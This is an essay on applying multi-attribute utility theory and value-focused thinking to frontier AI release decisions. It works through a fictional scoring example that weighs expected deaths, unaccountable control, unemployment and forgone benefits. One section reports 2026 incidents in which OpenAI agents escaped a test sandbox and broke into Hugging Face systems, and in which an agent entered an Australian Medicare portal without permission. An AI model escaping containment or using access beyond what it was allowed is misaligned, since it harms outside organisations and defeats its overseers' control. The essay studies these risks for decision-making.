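# Which outcomes to count in frontier AI decisions, and how to weigh them beyond expected deaths

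## How a decision with several kinds of consequence is scored

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Before a company trains or releases one, the company or a government with the authority to stop it has to decide whether to go ahead and on what terms. The decision can affect how many people die, since criminals or terrorists may use the model to build weapons. It can also affect who holds power, whether people can still correct AI systems that behave badly, how many workers lose their jobs, and how much useful medicine or science is delayed.

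The simplest way to compare the options is by expected deaths, calculated by multiplying each possible death toll by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of six million deaths and a certainty of 6,000 deaths both come to 6,000 expected deaths. The option with the lowest total ranks first. People disagree about whether that total is enough, and those who would add to it disagree about what to add and how much weight to give it.

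Two theories from decision analysis, the study of how to make hard choices in an orderly way, apply here. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, supplies the mathematics for combining several kinds of consequence into one score. Value-focused thinking, which Keeney developed later, covers the earlier step of working out what matters in the decision. People usually start from the options in front of them and only then look for criteria to judge them by. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* calls this order backward and recommends "values first", which means settling what matters before looking for options that would deliver it.

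Public safety offers a precedent for counting more than deaths. In *A value model for evaluating homeland security decisions*, Keeney and von Winterfeldt (2017) list aims they think practically everyone agrees on, including fewer deaths from terrorism, less damage to infrastructure, less inconvenience to the public, the protection of civil liberties and lower costs. Agreeing on these aims doesn't settle how much inconvenience is worth accepting to save one life, which has to be settled before a decision can be scored.

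### A release decision

Suppose a developer has finished training a model more capable than any on the market and has three options. Under option A, general release, anyone can use the model. Under option B, vetted users such as hospitals, universities and security firms get access first. Under option C, only the company can use the model. The case and all its numbers are fictional.

| Consequence | A: general release | B: vetted users first | C: internal use only | Range of the scale |
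|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 to 10,000 |
| Chance that a small group or AI systems gain lasting, unaccountable control | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0 to 1% |
| Person-years of unemployment | 1.5 million | 0.5 million | 0.25 million | 0 to 2 million |
| Benefits forgone | $0 | $20 billion | $100 billion | $0 to $100 billion |

A person-year of unemployment is one person out of work for one year. Benefits forgone are the money value of the products, treatments and research that a narrower option delays or prevents compared with general release. A lower number is better in all four rows.

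Deaths fall from A to C because fewer potential attackers can reach the model, so a developer that looked at expected deaths alone would choose C. But the chance of lasting control rises, on the assumption that a very capable model held by a single company gives its leaders, or the AI systems they run, an advantage that nobody outside can match or inspect. Different assumptions would produce different figures, and the method would work just as well on those.

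### Objectives, ends and means

An objective is something a decision is meant to achieve or avoid. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, give the example of a summer vacation, where the objectives might be to see a new part of the country, spend time outdoors and keep costs down. They note that other writers call objectives "criteria" or "goals".

In *Objectives Step of PrOACT*, a University of Missouri lecture for natural-resource managers, Brielle Thompson defines an objective as something that somebody wants, combined with a direction, more or less. "Maximize employment" is an objective. "Create 1,000 jobs" is a target because it sets a particular level of performance, and jobs beyond the 1,000th don't count toward it. "Monitor water quality" is an activity that people carry out to serve an objective they haven't yet named. An attribute is the scale used to measure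 how well one objective is achieved. In the table above, expected deaths is the attribute for the objective of fewer deaths.

Objectives that matter for their own sake in the decision at hand are called fundamental objectives, or ends. Those that matter only because they affect an end are called means. To tell them apart, Thompson recommends asking "why?" until there is no further reason to give. For example, a port authority might want ships to dump less ballast water because the water carries invasive species, which crowd out native species. If the authority, asked why that matters, can say only that it values native species in themselves, then protecting them is an end, and reducing ballast water and invasive species are means. By the same test, preventing theft of an AI model would be a means when the developer fears theft because of the deaths that could follow.

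If an authority scores only ballast water dumping, which matters because it harms native fish, it may cut the dumping and still lose the fish to something else. If it scores both, it counts the same consequence twice. An end also has to be something the decision can noticeably affect. "A flourishing civilization" may be the reason for caring about AI at all, but it is too broad to help anyone choose between releasing a model to vetted users and releasing it generally, because almost everything else that happens in the world affects it too.

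### Three types of attribute

An analyst can't use an objective such as "avoid lasting, unaccountable control" in a calculation until it has a scale. In *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, Keeney and Gregory (2005) complain that people typically give too little thought to choosing this scale, or attribute, and they distinguish natural, proxy and constructed attributes.

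A natural attribute measures the objective directly in an existing unit, such as dollars for cost. Expected deaths and person-years of unemployment are natural attributes. Dollars of benefits forgone are too, if the developer cares about money itself. If it cares about the patients and discoveries the money represents, dollars are a proxy for them.

*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) defines a proxy attribute as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. Thompson gives the example of counting yawns in a classroom to measure boredom. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, regulators have usually compared air pollution standards by parts per million of each pollutant, while the people affected care about health, visibility and jobs. Proxies are often easy to measure but hard to value. To say what a cut of ten parts per million is worth, someone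 must estimate how much illness it prevents, decide how much that illness matters, and combine the two judgements into one answer.

A constructed attribute, or constructed scale, is a set of described levels for an outcome that has no natural unit. Thompson gives an example for wetland damage from building projects, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, the project destroys no riverside land and restores at least 300 acres of estuary. At level 2, it neither destroys nor restores either kind of land. At level 5, it destroys at least 300 acres of each. The quality of the scale depends on the quality of these descriptions, since they take the place of a unit.

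The control row in the table does not fit neatly into any of these types. Its unit is a probability, which looks natural, but somebody had to define the event in words, much as the levels of a constructed scale have to be defined.

### Five properties of a good attribute

Keeney and Gregory want an attribute to be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Thompson explains each criterion in one line. The deaths and control rows of the release decision show how much can go wrong with each criterion.

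An unambiguous attribute has a clear relationship to its objective, so that two people who read the same number picture the same result. "6,000 expected deaths" falls short until somebody fixes the period and the comparison. Deaths within ten years of release are one thing and deaths within a century another, and either figure changes if rival companies would have released a similar model anyway. (The example leaves both unstated because they make no difference to the arithmetic. A real analysis could not.)

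A comprehensive attribute covers the full range of possible outcomes. Expected deaths do this well, ranging from none to a global catastrophe. The control attribute does this badly because it counts only complete and lasting cases. It would miss a faction using the model to capture a single ministry, or AI systems operating out of human control for a month before engineers shut them down.

Directness means that the attribute describes the consequence people care about, as a death toll does. The number of dangerous answers a model gives in testing is an indirect attribute, even if it helps predict the toll.

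An attribute is operational only if the information it needs can be obtained with reasonable effort. The control row is weakest on this criterion. There is no record of past cases from which to estimate the 0.4% chance for vetted access or the 0.9% chance for internal use, so both figures would have to come from expert judgement, and experts could differ by a factor of ten or more. Estimates of deaths from misuse are also uncertain, but analysts can base them partly on past attacks and accidents.

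The last property is that the people who use the result can understand it. Most readers know what a death is, but fewer have a feel for the difference between a 0.2% and a 0.9% chance, and restating these as 2 in 1,000 and 9 in 1,000 helps only a little.

An attribute rarely has all five properties. A constructed scale with several levels of lost control would be more comprehensive than a single probability, but it would also contain more wording that experts could interpret differently. Keeney and Gregory treat the choice among the three types of attribute as a separate decision and provide a decision model for it.

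### The additive formula

Once every objective has an attribute, the analyst needs a rule for combining them. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe the additive model as the one that analysts use most often:

*v*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ), where *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = 1

Here *x*₁ is the option's level on the first attribute, say 6,000 expected deaths. The function *v*₁ converts that level into a number from 0 (the worst level in the range) to 1 (the best). The weight *w*₁ is the share of the total score gained by moving the first attribute from worst to best. The remaining terms do the same for the other attributes, and *v*(*x*) is the option's total score. Adding the terms is valid only if the value of a change in one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others.

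The simplest conversion is a straight line:

*v*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = (worst level − *x*ᵢ) ÷ (worst level − best level)

For option A's deaths this gives (10,000 − 6,000) ÷ 10,000, or 0.4. A straight line treats the thousandth death as being as bad as the first. It also makes the decision maker neutral about risk, so a small chance of a vast toll scores the same as a smaller toll that is certain, if the expected deaths are equal. A guide for British civil servants, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), allows straight lines for a "light-touch" analysis and reserves curved scales, which can express diminishing returns, for fuller analyses.

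In this example, expected deaths, lasting control and benefits forgone each have a weight of 0.3, and unemployment has a weight of 0.1. Each cell below is the option's converted level multiplied by the weight for that outcome.

| Attribute | Weight | A: general release | B: vetted users first | C: internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.3 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
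| Chance of lasting control | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| Person-years of unemployment | 0.1 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875 |
| Benefits forgone | 0.3 | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0 × 0.3 = 0 |
| **Total score** | 1 | **0.685** | **0.705** | **0.3575** |

Vetted access comes out narrowly ahead of general release, and internal use is far behind.

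### Why a weight needs a range

Each weight measures the worth of a particular change, from the worst level on an outcome's scale to the best. The weights don't rank the outcomes by importance, and a good deal of bad analysis comes from reading them that way, as if deaths and money were equally important and unemployment a third as important as either. Parnell and Trainor point out that "how much do you prefer this measure to that one?" is an incomplete question, and that importance in that sense has no mathematical definition.

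The British guide uses the example of a family buying a car. If asked what matters, the family will put safety at or near the top. But if every car on the shortlist has almost the same safety rating, safety should get very little weight in this choice, however much the family cares about it, because choosing one car over another will barely change how safe they are.

Swing weighting builds this into how people set weights. A panel imagines an option at the worst level on every attribute: 10,000 expected deaths, a 1% chance of lasting control, two million person-years of unemployment and $100 billion of benefits forgone. It picks the attribute it would most like to swing to its best level, gives that swing 100 points, and rates the other swings against it. Suppose the panel values eliminating the deaths, eliminating the chance of lasting control and recovering the $100 billion equally, at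 100 points each, and values eliminating the unemployment a third as much. The points add up to 333⅓, and dividing each rating by that total gives weights of 0.3 each for deaths, lasting control and forgone benefits, and 0.1 for unemployment.

Changing a scale's range without adjusting its weight can change how the options rank. Suppose the analyst doubles the deaths scale to run from 0 to 20,000, perhaps to make room for a more dangerous option, but leaves the weight at 0.3. The three options' deaths now convert to 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9. Option A's total rises to 0.775 and option B's to 0.75, so general release overtakes vetted access. The facts about the options haven't changed, and neither has anyone's view of the value of life. The order changed because the same weight now applies to a range of twice as many deaths, so each death counts for half as much.

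Increasing the weight as the range grows fixes this problem. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) states this rule and reports experiments in which people adjusted their weights too little. In the stretched example, eliminating 20,000 expected deaths is worth 200 points, compared with 100 for eliminating 10,000. The weight on deaths rises to about 0.46, the other three weights shrink in proportion, and B ranks first again.

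Ranges can come from the options themselves, as in the British guide, where the best option on each criterion gets 100 and the worst gets 0. The analyst can also fix them in advance, which *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* (2009) calls global scaling. The release decision uses fixed ranges, which is why no option scores a full 1 for deaths. Fixed ranges let the developer add a fourth option, or drop one of the three, without changing the scales and having to set the weights again.

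### The exchange rates inside the weights

Choosing weights and ranges also sets rates of exchange between kinds of consequence. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines such a trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a given shortfall on another. When the scales are linear, dividing each weight by the length of its range gives the score per unit of that consequence, and the ratio of two such scores gives the rate of exchange.

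One expected death counts for 0.3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.00003 of a point. One billion dollars of benefits forgone counts for 0.3 ÷ 100, or 0.003 of a point. That is a hundred times as much, so one expected death counts the same as $10 million of benefits forgone. A person-year of unemployment counts for 0.1 ÷ 2,000,000, or 0.00000005 of a point, so it counts the same as about $16,700, and 600 person-years of unemployment equal one expected death.

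The full range for lasting control, one percentage point, has the same weight of 0.3 as the full range for deaths. A 1% chance of lasting control therefore counts as much as 10,000 deaths, or $100 billion. Certain control is far outside the range in the table, but the same rate applies, because in utility theory a 1% chance of an outcome counts for exactly a hundredth of the outcome itself. Under these weights, the certainty that a small group or AI systems take lasting, unaccountable control counts as much as one million deaths, or $10 trillion.

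A panel could settle on 0.3 and 0.3 without noticing that it had treated a million deaths as equal to the permanent loss of self-government. Some members would think the loss of self-government is far worse than a million deaths, and others would think it is less bad. Writing the comparison out lets them argue about it directly, which is hard to do with a decimal.

The same rates explain why the option with the fewest deaths scores lowest. Moving from vetted access to internal use saves 1,000 expected lives, worth $10 billion, and prevents 250,000 person-years of unemployment, worth about $4 billion. But it also raises the chance of lasting control by half a percentage point, which costs $50 billion, and gives up $80 billion of benefits to society, for a net loss of about $116 billion. A and B score much closer together. Vetted access saves 3,000 lives and prevents a million person-years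 of unemployment, worth roughly $47 billion together, but loses $40 billion through extra control risk and lost benefits, so its lead of 0.02 is worth less than $7 billion.

If the dollar values of control and unemployment stay the same, general release scores highest when a death is valued below about $7.8 million. Vetted access scores highest from there up to about $126 million, and internal use (C) does so only above that.

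## The view that deaths, with money, are enough

A decision maker could drop two of the four rows in the release decision and keep only expected deaths and benefits forgone. Economists already judge many safety rules roughly this way. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes the standard method, which multiplies expected deaths by the "value of a statistical life" to put deaths and money in the same unit. The value comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

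| | A: general release | B: vetted users first | C: internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths at $10 million each | $60 billion | $30 billion | $20 billion |
| Benefits forgone | $0 | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| **Total loss** | **$60 billion** | **$50 billion** | **$120 billion** |

If the developer counts only deaths, it chooses C. If it also counts the forgone benefits, it chooses B at any value of a life between about $6.7 million and $80 million. The full score, which also includes lasting control and unemployment, puts B first from about $7.8 million to $126 million. So for most of the values anyone is likely to propose, the developer would make the same choice whether or not it estimated the chance of lasting control. Without that estimate, it would not have to defend a number for which there are no past cases.

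That agreement is partly luck, because one of the two missing rows favours A, the other favours B, and they nearly cancel out. But someone who prefers the shorter list can fairly ask how often the extra rows will change a decision, and whether those changes will be improvements when the figures in the rows are so weak.

### The case for counting deaths

Deaths are easier to count than most of the effects an AI model might have on a society. Doctors certify them and governments register them, so an auditor who doubts a company's forecast can check it against the record some years later. Deaths are also harder to define away than an outcome such as lasting control. A company that wanted a better score on lasting control could argue that any control it gained would be accountable because its board can dismiss the chief executive.

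Counting deaths also makes it possible to compare AI with other dangerous industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. American aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A shared unit also lets regulators add risks together. American rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined.

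For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. An AI regulator that wanted to copy the accepted level would have to choose within a 100,000-fold range. Still, people can compare these levels and see the range only because the industries use a common measure of harm.

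Attributing a death to a model is much harder than counting it. A death is hard to redefine, but developers can change which deaths count as caused by a model by choosing a different baseline or period. They often estimate the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that they use different ones, including human performance, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If every developer measures against its rivals' latest release, each can report that it adds almost nothing while the total risk rises. Koessler and colleagues observe that a 12-month period would suit the business year but could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

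### Limits on likelihood and severity

Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" for a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before a company or regulator treats it as unacceptable. A threshold excludes some options without ranking the rest. If a regulator allowed at most 5,000 expected deaths, for example, the developer could not choose general release and would have to decide between B and C on other grounds.

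Their main argument for such limits is that the limits apply to harm itself. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which call for extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a weapon. A dangerous capability is an imperfect proxy for harm, because it may do little damage if criminals can't access the model or if society has good defences. Limits in a common unit would also let a company hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, whereas capability thresholds might allow far more danger from one than from the other. A company that sets its limit in advance can't wait to see the estimate before deciding what risk is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies are also free to find better ones.

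The main objection, which the same authors accept, is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the figures depend on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A company subject to a limit has a motive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty gives it plenty of room to do so. Regulators could ask for outside assessors, or have different assessors estimate separate steps of an attack so that none controls the final number.

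Someone also has to decide which of a general-purpose technology's many effects a developer should answer for, and how much risk is acceptable. The second decision requires putting a value on a life and deciding how cautious to be under uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model. That is a good reason to make them openly, but it doesn't improve the estimates.

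They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Risk thresholds should play a larger part if risk estimates improve. They suggest that regulators might begin with deaths, which are relatively easy to measure, but warn against neglecting discrimination, disinformation and social disruption because they are harder to measure. This supports starting with deaths but doesn't show that deaths are enough.

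Industry has moved in the same direction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from a body that works with frontier developers, grants that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society, but calls them hard to implement. AI developers lack the long records and well-understood failures that aviation regulators can use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is stricter and grades developers on whether they state the most risk they will accept, ideally as a probability with a number of deaths or an amount of damage. One developer scored 8% for defining its risk tolerance because readers could only infer it from descriptions of dangerous capabilities.

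### Whether one large accident is worse than many small ones

Adding up expected deaths makes one accident that kills 1,000 people as bad as 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Some analysts accept deaths as the measure but reject that equality. They count an accident with *N* deaths as *N*ᵅ (*N* to the power alpha). Setting α to 1 gives the ordinary death toll, while setting it above 1 gives each death more weight in a larger accident.

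| Deaths in one accident | α = 1 | α = 1.2 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 251 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,981 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 million | 15.8 million | 1 trillion |

At α = 1.2, the accident with 1,000 deaths counts for about four times as much as 1,000 separate deaths, and at α = 2, a thousand times as much.

Koessler and colleagues report that Dutch nuclear regulators build a strong aversion of this kind into their limits. The yearly likelihood they accept falls a hundredfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, from one in 100,000 for an accident with 10 deaths to one in 10 million for 100 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000.

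The exponent α could easily decide the release case, even if the developer's beliefs about what will happen stay the same. Suppose that under general release the 6,000 expected deaths come from 60 attacks that kill 100 people each. Under vetted access, the 3,000 expected deaths come from a one-in-a-thousand chance that thieves steal the model and use it to kill three million people. With α = 1, vetted access is half as bad as general release. With α = 1.2, general release counts for about 15,000 and vetted access for about 59,000. With α = 2, general release counts for 600,000 and vetted access for nine billion.

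One reason to choose an exponent above 1 is that a large enough disaster does harm beyond the deaths it causes. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a thought experiment in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths, which has the same expected toll. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would do society far more than a million times the harm of losing 200 people. That seems right, presumably because hospitals, farms and government would collapse. But an analyst could estimate those consequences directly instead of hiding them in an exponent.

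### Equal risks and large accidents

A second difficulty for exponents above 1 comes from fairness. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney (1980) shows that people who judge outcomes by the number of deaths and who, other things being equal, prefer individual risks to be balanced across the population must be "risk prone" about that number. They must prefer a gamble over the death toll to a certain toll with the same average, which is the opposite of a special aversion to large accidents.

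In one situation, Ann will certainly die and Ben will certainly live. In another, each has an independent 50% chance of dying. Both situations have one expected death, but the second seems fairer because Ann and Ben face the same danger. It also has a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.

Under the power model, Ann's certain death counts as a harm of 1. The equal risks have an expected harm of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2ᵅ, because there is a 50% chance of one death and a 25% chance of two. This equals 1 when α is 1, about 1.07 when α is 1.2, and 1.5 when α is 2. The fairer situation has the lower expected harm only if α is below 1, but giving large accidents extra weight requires α above 1, so a regulator can't use the same exponent to do both.

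The conflict between fairness and avoiding disaster depends on the risks being independent. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Ben dies, each has a 50% risk, but exactly one of them will die. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) start with two people who have independent risks of one-half and one-quarter, so both die with probability one-eighth. Evening out the risks at three-eighths each is fairer, and it can lower the chance of a double death to zero, leave it at one-eighth or raise it to three-eighths, depending on how the two risks are linked.

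Many of the deaths in the release decision would be linked, since one stolen model or one attack on a power grid could endanger thousands of people at once, so Keeney's result can't determine the exponent α for that decision. But it weakens the assumption that caring about anything besides the average number of deaths requires setting α above 1, and it makes simply counting expected deaths look like a reasonable middle position.

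### What people choose

Most surveys don't find the special fear of large accidents that an exponent above 1 would represent. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies in which people chose between risks to other people's lives. In 13 of them, respondents leaned toward accepting the possibility of a larger accident. They leaned against it in three, and the other three were mixed. In a survey of 222 people about the London Underground, 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident would be worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse.

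Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) make the fullest case against the power model in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*. In one of their studies, summarised by Rheinberger and Treich, several hundred students chose between reducing the frequency of accidents that kill one person and reducing the frequency of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. This is evidence against an exponent above 1, but it doesn't support a plain count of expected deaths either, since most of the students turned down a reduction in expected deaths.

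Answers to questions about fairness are less stable. Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's idea by asking whether one unidentified person in a group should die for certain or everyone should face a small independent risk. Most chose the certain death, which rules out a larger toll. According to Rheinberger and Treich, 100 of the 118 respondents approved of it, but in a later replication 42 of 53 preferred the independent risks.

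All of this evidence comes from hypothetical questions, most of which concerned fewer than 1,000 lives. It gives little guidance on how people would compare 3,000 separate deaths with a small chance of three million deaths. For ordinary accidents, though, the surveys give regulators no good reason to claim that the public supports a high exponent.

### Accidents as signals

Slovic and colleagues argue that no function of the death toll can represent what an accident does to society, so they don't conclude that regulators should return to α = 1. Their reason is that people also treat accidents as signals of future trouble. An accident that does little direct harm can have immense consequences if it leads people to think worse ones are likely.

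In a study of 21 women, worry about an accident and the wish to prevent others like it depended on what the accident revealed, not on how many people it killed. A minor failure in a poorly understood technology can change people's estimate of the risk from every similar machine, whereas a bus crash that kills many people on an icy road may teach them little about buses. Such a small, all-female sample is weak evidence about the public at large, but some well-known accidents fit the same pattern.

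In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died in the accident, and health researchers have not established that the small release of radiation killed anyone later. The cleanup lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Regulators tightened safety rules, opposition to nuclear power grew, and the United States did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident was not the only cause, as utilities had already begun cancelling orders. A model that records the accident as *N*ᵅ still gives it a score of zero for any positive α.

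The Fukushima disaster of 2011 shows another gap. Three reactors on Japan's east coast melted down after an earthquake and tsunami. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation. Well over 100,000 people left their homes, some for years and some for good, and local authorities have linked more than 2,000 deaths to the hardships that followed, especially the evacuation. A careful count would include those deaths but still miss the people who survived and lost their homes, their work and their neighbours.

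Keeney allowed for some of this in another paper from the same year. *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities* divides the consequences of deaths into a direct personal impact and an indirect impact on society, models preferences for each separately, and then combines them. This improves on a single exponent, but both parts still start from people dying, so the model has no obvious place for an accident like Three Mile Island, which caused no immediate deaths.

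### AI incidents that killed no one

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody died, but in November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the hack. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

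The other incident took place in Australia, where an OpenAI agent entered a government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the site held aggregate data on health spending. This suggests that direct harm to patients was small, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable". Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose it. The government ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

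Officials responded partly because the incidents showed that agents could enter other organisations' systems without permission, and partly because of the company's conduct, including the delay in Australia. A lawsuit or an inquiry doesn't prove that an incident was important, since officials can overreact. But a developer that looked only at deaths would have had no reason to treat either case differently from a week without incidents.

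### Whether later deaths and costs cover the signal

Someone who wants to count only deaths and money can reasonably reply that a signal matters because of what it predicts. If an incident shows that a technology is more dangerous than people thought, the analyst should raise the estimate of future deaths. If it leads to lawsuits, cleanup bills or delays, the analyst should include those as costs. Counting public alarm separately would then count the same consequences twice.

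The release decision shows how well expected deaths can take account of an incident that killed no one, without any new measure. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a company's own testing environment, so it bears on option C, internal use only. Suppose it persuades the developer to double its estimate for C from 2,000 expected deaths to 4,000, while leaving the other estimates unchanged. The developer would then switch from C to B, which has 3,000 expected deaths.

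Counting deaths and money also captures much of the harm from Three Mile Island. The cleanup and the lost electricity have prices. If utilities burned more coal because they built fewer reactors afterward, the deaths from the extra air pollution count too. The public's reaction may be a mistake when it misjudges a danger, but the reaction still has real costs that a developer can include.

However, using signals in this way removes much of the death count's original appeal. An auditor can check that the Hugging Face incident killed nobody, but not whether it should add 2,000 expected deaths to option C, or 200, or none. The forecast depends on the same kind of expert judgement that made the control row look so weak beside the deaths row. A company would also find it much easier to dispute what a warning means than to deny a death.

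Fukushima is a hard case for measuring every loss other than deaths in money. Compensation and rebuilding costs capture part of what displaced people lost, and an economist could ask how much they would have paid to stay in their homes. Ziosi and colleagues caution that cost-benefit analysis struggles with hard-to-quantify harms and is poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty. An analyst could still put a price on lost communities, privacy and self-government. But "money" would then be the unit for a longer list of ends, each needing its own estimate and exchange rate, rather than just the forgone benefits in the table.

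Lasting, unaccountable control is the hardest case for this view because it need not cause deaths or financial losses. A small group could take permanent power over a country and keep its people alive, employed and supplied with the best medicine AI can produce. The outcome would then look excellent in terms of both deaths and money, and anyone who still thought it a disaster would need some other reason.

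## The view that each end needs its own measure

One reason to give each end its own measure is that people want a say in how they live, and comfort under rulers nobody can remove doesn't make up for losing it. A developer that agrees has an end that neither deaths nor money measures. In value-focused thinking, the developer gives that end its own attribute and weighs it alongside the others. Deciding when to stop adding attributes is harder, because anything people fear from AI could get one, and many of those fears turn out to be about the same few losses.

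The release decision could count at least five outcomes: casualties from misuse, loss of control, power concentration, economic disruption and the erosion of safety norms. Some of these are bad mainly because they lead to others on the list.

### Listing what matters

Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for oil and gas engineers, explains how to list a decision's objectives. Each person involved writes down everything they hope the decision will achieve. They work separately because people in a group tend to stay close to what others have already mentioned. Many think they have finished within 15 minutes, and Keeney then advises them to double the length of the list. Doubling the list helps because people left to themselves often miss up to half of the objectives they later call important, according to *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010).

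Each person then asks why each item matters. In Keeney's example of an oil pipeline, safety procedures lead to sound construction. Sound construction prevents accidents that would kill people and damage the environment, so only lives and the environment are ends in this example.

How far to follow the chain from means to ends depends on what the decision maker can do. In an example from Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, a regulator could try to reduce carbon monoxide emissions, the concentration of the gas in the air, people's exposure to it, or the illness it causes. The first three matter because they lead to illness, and a regulator that aims to reduce illness has more tools than one that aims only to reduce emissions.

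Wish lists also contain items that should be removed. Keeney's *Countering Terrorism*, an essay from the months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, discusses a public warning by Gray Davis, then governor of California, that terrorists might try to destroy the state's major bridges. Critics said the information was not credible, and Davis replied that he would have been kicking himself if he had kept quiet and something had happened. Keeney considers a governor's regret insignificant beside the lives, injuries, fear and disruption at stake.

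A developer's list would probably include "release before our competitors", and the end this serves depends on why the company wants to be first. If it wants the revenue, being first is a means to money. If it believes its competitors are more careless, the ends are preventing deaths and loss of control, and its analysts should reflect that belief in their estimates for those outcomes.

### Casualties from misuse

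"Misuse" describes how people get hurt, while the end is that fewer people get hurt. A death counts equally whether a terrorist poisoned the person or an AI system gave a hospital the wrong dose. So casualties from misuse belong in the same row as casualties from accidents and from AI systems that nobody can correct.

A count of deaths measures most of this end but omits injuries. An attack on a water supply might kill 50 people and leave thousands with lasting organ damage. The simplest fix is to count each serious injury as a fraction of a death. Suppose the model's misuse seriously injures ten people for each one it kills under every option, and a panel counts an injury as a tenth of a death. The casualty figure for every option then doubles. That has the same effect as raising the value of a death from $10 million to $20 million, and vetted access still ranks first. Injuries would change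 the ranking only if the ratio of injuries to deaths were much higher under one option than under another.

Some misuse does neither kind of harm. Stolen money belongs in the dollar row. Blackmail and fabricated sexual images hurt people in ways that are poorly measured by dollars or injuries. If a developer expects these harms to differ much between its options, it would need another row for them.

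### Whether deaths caused on purpose should count for more

Putting every death in one row assumes that a murder counts the same as an accident, which surveys give some reason to doubt. The economist W. Kip Viscusi asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of risks. They valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Study by W. Kip Viscusi looks at values assigned to fatalities*.

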